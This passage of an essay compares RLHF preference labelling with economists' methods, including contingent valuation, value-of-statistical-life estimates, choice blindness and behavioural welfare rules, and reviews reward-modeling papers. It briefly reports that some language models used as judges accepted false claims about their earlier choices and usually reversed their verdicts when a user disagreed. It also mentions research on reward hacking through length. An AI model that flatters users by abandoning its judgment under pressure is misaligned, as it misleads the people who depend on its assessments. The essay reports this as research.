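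In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2022, Skalse and Abate studied which modeling mistakes are safe. They found the logit model fairly robust. For example, if the person's most likely action is always the best one, the inferred reward still leads to the best policy, even if the model is wrong about the rest of the noise. But assuming the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities can produce a reward that leads to the wrong actions. In the earlier example, Rosa wanted $1,200 for the risk and took it partly for a promotion worth $500 the next year. An analyst who used a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.95 would infer that she wanted $975, which gives a VSL of $9.75 million instead of $12 million.

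A semiparametric method still gives each answer a score, but it estimates the curve relating score differences to people's choices from the data instead of assuming its shape. The shape can matter a lot. Suppose people prefer A to B 73 percent of the time and C to D 94 percent of the time. Under the logit formula, the second difference in scores is 2.8 times as large as the first. If a tenth of choices are coin flips and the rest follow the logit formula, it is 4 times as large. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) develops a method for language models that treats the curve as unknown. Such methods still assume that one curve fits every comparison, which is doubtful when some annotators are more careful than others.

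### Randomised comparisons

Developers can choose at random which answers annotators see, whereas economists can almost never randomly assign people to jobs such as roofing or accountancy. Random assignment stops annotators' tastes from influencing which pairs they judge, and random order removes any advantage from appearing first.

But it doesn't separate length from accuracy if the longer answers are also more accurate. The developer has to change one feature at a time. In the example above, they could add 100 words of padding to an answer and ask annotators to compare the two versions. If annotators care only about accuracy, they will choose the padded version about half the time. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 50 percent from the misleading 59 percent in the original data.

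Researchers have started to build such edits into training. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write some pairs of answers that differ in a quality that should matter, such as accuracy, and others that differ mainly in things that should not. The reward model learns to tell apart the answers in the first kind of pair and to score those in the second kind as ties. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead penalises a reward model whose scores depend on features that the developer considers irrelevant. Edits are better evidence when they change only the intended feature, but a rewrite that adds length may also change the tone or introduce a mistake. The penalty needs no rewrites, but it can remove credit for real quality that happens to go with length.

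*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that the people who judge the answers in preference datasets have often written the prompts too, so the prompts are not randomly assigned. If experts ask technical questions and prefer short answers, while beginners ask simple questions and prefer long ones, a reward model may learn that technical questions call for short answers. It will then favor answers that explain too little when a beginner asks a technical question. Assigning prompts to annotators at random would separate the effect of expertise from the effect of question type, but people would then be judging answers to questions they had no reason to ask.

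## Surveys, mistakes and which choices should count

RLHF labels resemble stated preferences more than revealed ones, because annotators don't have to live with the answers they pick. Economists have argued for decades about how far to trust stated preferences.

### Contingent valuation

Many people who will never visit Alaska would still pay something to keep oil off its beaches. No purchase or job reveals this value, so economists ask about it in surveys, a method they call contingent valuation. Researchers describe a programme, such as tugs to escort oil tankers, and ask each person whether they would vote for it if it added a randomly chosen amount to their taxes. Suppose 70 percent vote yes at $10, 40 percent at $50 and nobody at $100. Then 40 percent would pay at least $50 and another 30 percent at least $10, so the average household would pay at least $23. Across 100 million households,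 that comes to at least $2.3 billion.

Sums like this became controversial after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989. Carson (2012) recalls in *Contingent Valuation* that he and his colleagues, working for the state, estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Another study valued the lost recreation at only $4 million. Exxon settled for about $3 billion in total, then held a conference to present research it had sponsored, which concluded that such surveys were unreliable. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked six experts, led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, to judge whether the surveys were reliable.

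### Answers that cost nothing

People may say in surveys that they would pay more than they really would. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, describe a Norwegian study in which people said they would pay significantly more to join an environmental organisation than they paid when given the chance. In Montana, more people offered money to protect river fish when the donation was hypothetical. A survey about strawberries sometimes overestimated the number of buyers by as much as 50 percent. Carson describes a later review, which found that people in experiments typically said they would pay 1.35 times what others actually paid.

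Carson argues that these comparisons are unfair to good surveys, because the experimenters told people that their answers would have no effect. In a good survey, people believe that the government will take the result into account and that everyone will have to pay if the programme goes ahead. Economists call such a survey consequential. Carson and Theodore Groves showed that voting honestly is the best strategy in a consequential survey, provided the question offers one programme at one price and the answer doesn't affect later offers.

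Carson and his colleagues also collected 616 comparisons between survey estimates and estimates from behaviour, such as how much people spend on travelling to a fishing site. On average, the survey estimates were 11 percent lower. This is fairly good evidence that survey estimates needn't be too high, although Carson noticed selective publication among the studies. The comparisons also cover things people use, so they are weaker evidence about survey estimates for beaches that most respondents will never see.

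Both sides have a stake in the debate. Carson has run these surveys for governments for decades, and his best-known critic, the economist Jerry Hausman, edited the volume of research that Exxon sponsored. Hausman (2012), in an article also called *Contingent Valuation*, concluded that the method was hopeless. Whitehead (2013) announced a reply that disputed Hausman's reading of the evidence and called the debate unfinished.

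### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

A harder problem is that people often offer about the same amount however large the benefit is. In the best-known case, shoppers would pay as much on average to save 2,000 birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 200,000. Arrow and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with consistent choices, since people who would pay a fair sum to save the first 2,000 birds should pay at least something to save the next 198,000.

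The wording of the question may partly explain the result. It described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", so both losses may have sounded trivial. When another researcher repeated the study with losses of 1 and 10 percent, people offered considerably more to prevent the larger loss.

A scope test checks for this problem by asking one group about a small benefit and another group about a large one. Carson found 30 such tests in which people offered to pay more for the larger benefit. In two careful surveys, about chemical deposits off Los Angeles and a conservation zone in Australia, people offered nearly twice as much. These results show that people can respond to the size of a benefit, but not that they respond by the right amount. That is harder to judge because nobody knows how much more a second stretch of coast should be worth.

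Economists know that halving a small reduction in the risk of death should halve what people would pay for it. *Annexe 4* (2020), a British government review, reports that many studies found that what people would pay changed less than proportionally. Suppose people say they would pay $500 to cut their yearly risk by 1 in 10,000, and $600 to cut it by 2 in 10,000. The first answer implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $5 million, and the second implies $3 million. Researchers could then raise or lower the VSL just by changing the size of the risk reduction they ask about.

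Carson accepts that people often misunderstand low probabilities in surveys, as they do when they buy insurance, and says that pictures help. Hausman concludes more harshly that respondents are often "inventing their answers on the fly". This seems close to the truth for tiny risks, unless the survey passes a scope test. Even so, stated preferences remain part of the evidence on the VSL. Carson reports that surveys give VSLs somewhat below those from wage studies but of the same order of magnitude, and OECD's *Sources and characteristics of meta-data on VSL* includes studies of both kinds.

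### Safeguards that labelling could adopt

Arrow and colleagues concluded that a well-run survey could be "reliable enough to be the starting point" for a court's assessment of damages. Their standards were strict. Researchers should interview a random sample, preferably in person, remind people of what else they could do with the money, let them decline to vote, ask why they voted as they did, and archive the data. They would treat a survey as unreliable if people misunderstood the task or if their answers didn't vary enough with the scope of the damage.

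RLHF falls well short of this. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, compare it with survey research and find weaknesses in what developers measure, whose views they sample and how they combine the answers. Nathan Lambert, in the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes that feedback reflects the interface used to collect it as well as people's preferences.

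Letting annotators say they have no preference would be an easy improvement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found someone in the PRISM dataset who rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. This person probably had no opinion of the reply and gave a number because the form required one.

Developers could also repeat some questions in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are. When the same person rated two requests with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

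Someone who contradicts themselves may still have a preference, though. A person who follows the logit model and picks answer A 73 percent of the time will contradict themselves on 39 percent of repeated questions, compared with 50 percent for someone who picks at random. A developer would need nearly 90 repeated questions to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. Repeated questions are therefore better for measuring the quality of a whole dataset than for deciding whose answers to discard.

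Dropping inconsistent annotators can also change the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing the highly inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the labels towards permissiveness. The scale may explain part of the pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything at 100 will rarely disagree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

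Developers could use scope tests in RLHF as well. They could ask one group to compare a correct medical answer with a version containing one dangerous error, and another group to compare it with a version containing five. If both groups choose the correct answer 73 percent of the time, the reward function will score the version with five errors no lower than the version with one. As with the birds, the developers should then ask people why. Some may reasonably think that one dangerous error makes an answer useless, while others may have noticed only the first.

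Because surveys measure relative values better than absolute ones, Arrow and colleagues also proposed that the government value a few standard oil spills carefully and that later surveys ask whether a new spill would be worse than Spill A or Spill B. Developers could likewise have every annotator compare new answers with a few standard ones, including answers to other prompts. These comparisons would help put scores for different prompts on one scale, which ordinary labels can't do.

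Making labels consequential would be harder. A developer can tell annotators that their choices will shape a product used by millions, but Carson and Groves's result requires that an answer affect only the proposal being voted on. A label changes a reward function that scores many other answers, so annotators who care about the outcome may have a reason to misreport their preferences, as in the Borda count example. Annotators who don't care have no such reason, but they also have little reason to consider their answers carefully.

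### Choice blindness

In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps, and many explained in detail why they preferred the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tried the same swap on RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. On four of those trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called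 Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The written reasons suggest that people were more aware of the swaps than the 9 percent implies. In 34.5 percent of swaps, the explanation fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, so the person still had some memory of it. The explanation fitted the substituted answer in 21 percent and was too vague to match either in 35.5 percent. Nine people who never objected described the trick afterwards, and they may have noticed it but not wanted to complain.

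Wu concludes that the task partly creates the preferences that RLHF records. The experiment supports this only indirectly. The swap came after people had chosen, and real labelling has no swap, so a developer would have recorded the original choice correctly. Someone can also choose an answer for good reasons and forget it a minute later. Asking the same people to choose again the following week would be a more direct test, and Wu lists this as future work. The result does show that a written justification is weak evidence that an annotator thought carefully, which weakens the case for the NOAA panel's advice to ask people why they voted as they did.

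In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels in a standard dataset to see whether developers would notice unreliable ones. When Wu reversed 30 percent at random, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 4.5 percentage points, but the model now ranked 20 percent of test pairs differently. When Wu instead reversed the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the closest scores, the model ranked 40 percent of test pairs differently. People probably make most of their arbitrary choices on close pairs, so a test with random errors will make a reward model look more robust than it is.

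Language models aren't an obvious replacement for human annotators. Wu asked 15 models to compare answers, then calmly told each one that it had made the opposite choice. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 percent of the time. When Wu instead disagreed with the models' real choices and urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91 percent of the time.

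### Combining what people say with what they do

Surveys can be useful even when people's forecasts of their own behaviour are wrong. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses survey answers to sort people into types, then compares people's actual choices within each type.

Suppose an economist wants to know how a higher premium affects the share of workers who take a risky job. Half of all workers get an offer with a $500 premium and half get one with $1,000, but employers make the higher offers mostly in towns where people mind danger less. In a survey beforehand, bold workers put their chance of accepting such a job at 90 percent and cautious workers at 40 percent. Both overstate it:

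| | Accept at $500 | Accept at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bold workers | 60% | 80% |
| Cautious workers | 10% | 20% |
| Everyone who got that offer | 20% | 68% |
| Equal mix of bold and cautious | 35% | 50% |

Bold workers receive 80 percent of the higher offers and 20 percent of the lower ones, so the premium seems to raise acceptance by 48 percentage points. When the economist weights the two types equally at each premium, the effect is 15 points. The survey's overstatement doesn't bias this estimate, because the economist uses the answers only to tell the types apart.

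The general formula is

share who would accept at premium x = Σ (share of people who gave answer p) × (share of those who accept at x)

where the sum runs over the possible survey answers p. It works only if the answers capture every trait that affects both the offers people get and their choices, and if some people who gave each answer received each offer. If the survey and the choices come from different people, the method gives a range instead of a single figure.

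Méango and colleagues applied it to retirement. In a 2016 survey, Americans under 65 estimated how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good, and if it was bad. A 2018 follow-up recorded their actual health and work. Their forecasts implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates based on their actual behavior were smaller, and adjusting for the survey answers barely changed those estimates. In this case, what people said about themselves was a bigger source of error than hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy people.

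Developers could try something similar with users who agree to it. A tutoring service could ask students how likely they are to finish a set of exercises with short or detailed explanations, and then record what they do with each. This would separate the effect of the explanations from differences between the students who ask for each kind. It would not show whether finishing the exercises was good for the students.

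### Discarding choices made in poor conditions

The same person can therefore choose differently, in surveys and in real life, when only the wording or the setting changes. Traditional welfare economics cannot resolve these conflicts, because it treats every choice as evidence of what is good for the person. Behavioural welfare economists try to decide which choices should count as evidence.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed the best-known rule in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They distinguish the options from the conditions of the choice, such as the wording, the time of day or which option comes first. One option is unambiguously better for a person than another if, under every condition that counts, the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choice depends on the condition, the rule doesn't rank the two options.

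Suppose a worker will take an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death for $800 when the employer describes it as a 99.99 percent chance of survival, but wants $1,300 when the employer calls it a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the risky job is better for this worker at any premium above $1,300 and worse at any premium below $800. Between the two, the worker's choice depends on the description, so the rule doesn't rank the jobs, and the VSL is a range from $8 million to $13 million.

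An economist can narrow the range with independent evidence that the person misunderstood a choice. If a quiz showed that the worker had read 99.99 percent as 99.999 percent, the economist could discard the choice made under that wording, and the VSL would be $13 million. Bernheim and Rangel look for such evidence in research on attention, memory and learning. They don't allow an economist to discard a choice just because it seems unwise.

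Following this rule is more honest than averaging the two answers to get $10.5 million, but it has drawbacks. Some ranges will be too wide to guide a decision. The rule also catches only mistakes that produce contradictions, so it misses a worker who underestimates the danger under every wording, unless someone measures that worker's beliefs. And as the proofs about biased users showed, some mistakes can't be detected from choices at all.

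A developer applying the rule to labels would treat the two ratings of the reactor request as a reason to check whether the annotator understood both versions. If one version contained jargon the annotator didn't know, the developer could drop that rating. If the annotator understood both, the developer should record the rating as a range from 0 to 100, although most reward models can't use a range.

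### What pharmacists buy

The choices of people who know more about a product can provide a benchmark for how often other buyers make mistakes. Bart Bronnenberg and colleagues used this idea in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015) to study American shoppers choosing between brand-name headache pills and cheaper store brands with the same active ingredient. The average shopper chose the brand-name pills 26 percent of the time, and pharmacists only 9 percent. If pharmacists differ from other people only in what they know, about two thirds of the average shopper's brand-name purchases are mistakes.

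Headache pills suit this method unusually well because the products are nearly identical, which leaves little room for differences in taste. The method is harder to apply to dangerous jobs. An economist might compare the pay that safety inspectors and other workers want for the same risk, but people may become inspectors because they care more about safety.

Developers already do something similar when they pay doctors to judge medical answers. Doctors know better than most patients whether an answer is accurate, so their choices are a good benchmark for accuracy. But patients may have good reasons to want more detail or reassurance than doctors would choose, which makes doctors' choices a poor benchmark for how much of either to include. A developer could have doctors mark the errors and then let patients choose between the corrected answers.

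### The rational agent inside

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the idea of correcting people's choices in this way. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), they argue that behavioural economists picture each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, then try to strip away the shell to find out what the agent wants. But psychology gives no reason to believe that such an agent exists.

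Their example is a diner who takes cake when the cafeteria displays it prominently and fruit when it doesn't. It's hard to treat the display as a source of error and ask what the diner would choose without it, because the cafeteria has to put the cake somewhere and the diner may know everything relevant about both foods. Seeing the cake may just make the diner want it more. The same could happen to someone with perfect knowledge, attention and self-control, so removing the mistakes needn't leave a stable preference.

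The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct particular mistakes without believing in an inner agent. If a worker takes a job because of a misprint in the safety record, we can ask what they would have done with the right figure, even if they have no complete ranking of jobs. Bernheim also defended his approach by arguing that people often form judgments only when they have to choose. He thinks economists should respect those judgments unless the person misunderstood the options.

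These replies work for the misprint, where there is a fact to correct. They don't help with the choice between cake and fruit, which Bernheim's rule leaves unranked. The objection is most damaging to methods meant to find one true preference behind every inconsistent choice. Sugden would stop looking for true preferences and judge policies by how much opportunity they give people to get what they want, whatever that turns out to be. This standard suits shops and cafeterias better than reward learning, because a system that acts on someone's behalf has to pick something.

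### Learning with biased labels

AI researchers have mostly assumed that a true reward exists behind people's biased choices, and have tried to find it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues asked whether a neural network could learn from data how a person makes decisions. In simulations, learning the bias could give better rewards than assuming the wrong one. But the network only approximated the planning process, and the resulting errors were much larger than the benefit. They concluded that researchers should combine data with what psychologists already know about people's biases.

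Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan showed in *Human irrationality* (2021), also with simulated people, that knowing the bias can even make inference easier. When a worker who never makes mistakes accepts a risky job, an observer learns only an upper limit on the worker's price for the risk. But in the earlier logit example, an observer who knew the noise scale could work out the price itself from how often workers accepted, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Chan and colleagues also found that treating a systematic bias as random noise can be worse than learning nothing from the person's behaviour.

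Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply a rough form of this knowledge to language models. In the logit model, they replace the noise scale with its inverse, β, which they call rationality. Most developers use the same β for every label. Horter and colleagues ask a language model to estimate the chance D that a particular label reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

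β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a label with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and a label with a D of 0.9 gets a β of 0.02.

One of their examples is the Linda problem, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Linda is a former philosophy student who cares about discrimination, and most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If three annotators choose the wrong answer and one chooses the right answer, fixing β at 1 gives the wrong answer a fitted reward 1.1 higher than the right answer's. If the three wrong labels have a D of 0.9 and the right one has a D of 0.1, the right answer's fitted reward is 3.6 higher.

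Horter and colleagues tested the method on a set of about 30,000 questions covering 29 biases, using simulated labels. They trained one language model with a fixed β and another with a β that varied by label, and measured how often each gave the unbiased answer:

| Biased labels for each unbiased one | Fixed β | Varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

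Before this training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4 percent of the time, so the varying β raised that rate rather than only limiting its decline. Performance on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed.

Most of the improvement depends on how well the language model that judges the labels detects each bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, the method raised the share of unbiased answers by more than 80 percentage points. For the four it detected with less than 55 percent accuracy, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also used a few examples with known answers to reverse the judge's verdicts on biases it tended to get backwards. The method thus works much like replacing annotators' opinions with the judge's wherever the two disagree. The method has not been tested on labels from real people, whose biases may be harder to detect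 than those in questions written to display them.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model decides that people don't want what they chose. They reply that they intervene only where decades of experiments have shown that people reason badly. This is convincing for the Linda problem, where logic determines the answer, but less so for a worker who refuses $2,000 to take a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. A judge might see an irrational fear of small risks and give the refusal almost no weight, although the worker may have young children and a VSL well above $20 million. If the judge does this to every cautious worker, the fitted VSL will fall and seem more rational.

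A safer rule would lower β only for mistakes that the annotator would acknowledge. Developers could test this by explaining the suspected error to a sample of annotators and asking them to choose again. Most people would probably change their answer about Linda after seeing the logic. If the cautious workers still refused the $2,000, their first answers should count in full.

### Whether preferences are the right target

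In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even well-informed, consistent preferences are a poor summary of what people value. A system that knows only which answer a person preferred can't tell whether they found it kinder, fairer or just shorter, and these reasons matter when it has to decide what to do in a new situation.

Some values may also be impossible to put on one scale. Suppose someone can't decide between becoming a nurse and becoming a musician. If the two careers were equal in value, an extra $100 a year for nursing would be enough to decide it. For most people it wouldn't be, so the careers are neither equal nor ranked, and giving each a single score can't represent that. The logit model would treat the person's hesitation as noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that leaving such options unranked can be rational.

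"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their role, which the people affected would negotiate. We don't expect an accountant to do whatever a client prefers, and a good one will refuse to hide income. Similarly, a medical chatbot might have to mention a serious side effect even to users who would rather not read about it.

Written standards avoid some of the problems with labels, since a duty to mention side effects doesn't depend on how an annotator felt when comparing two paragraphs. But people disagree about standards too, and developers would still need to ask them which ones they could accept, with the usual survey difficulties of wording and scope. The strongest argument for written standards is that people can read and dispute a rule before a system follows it, which is much harder to do with a reward function.
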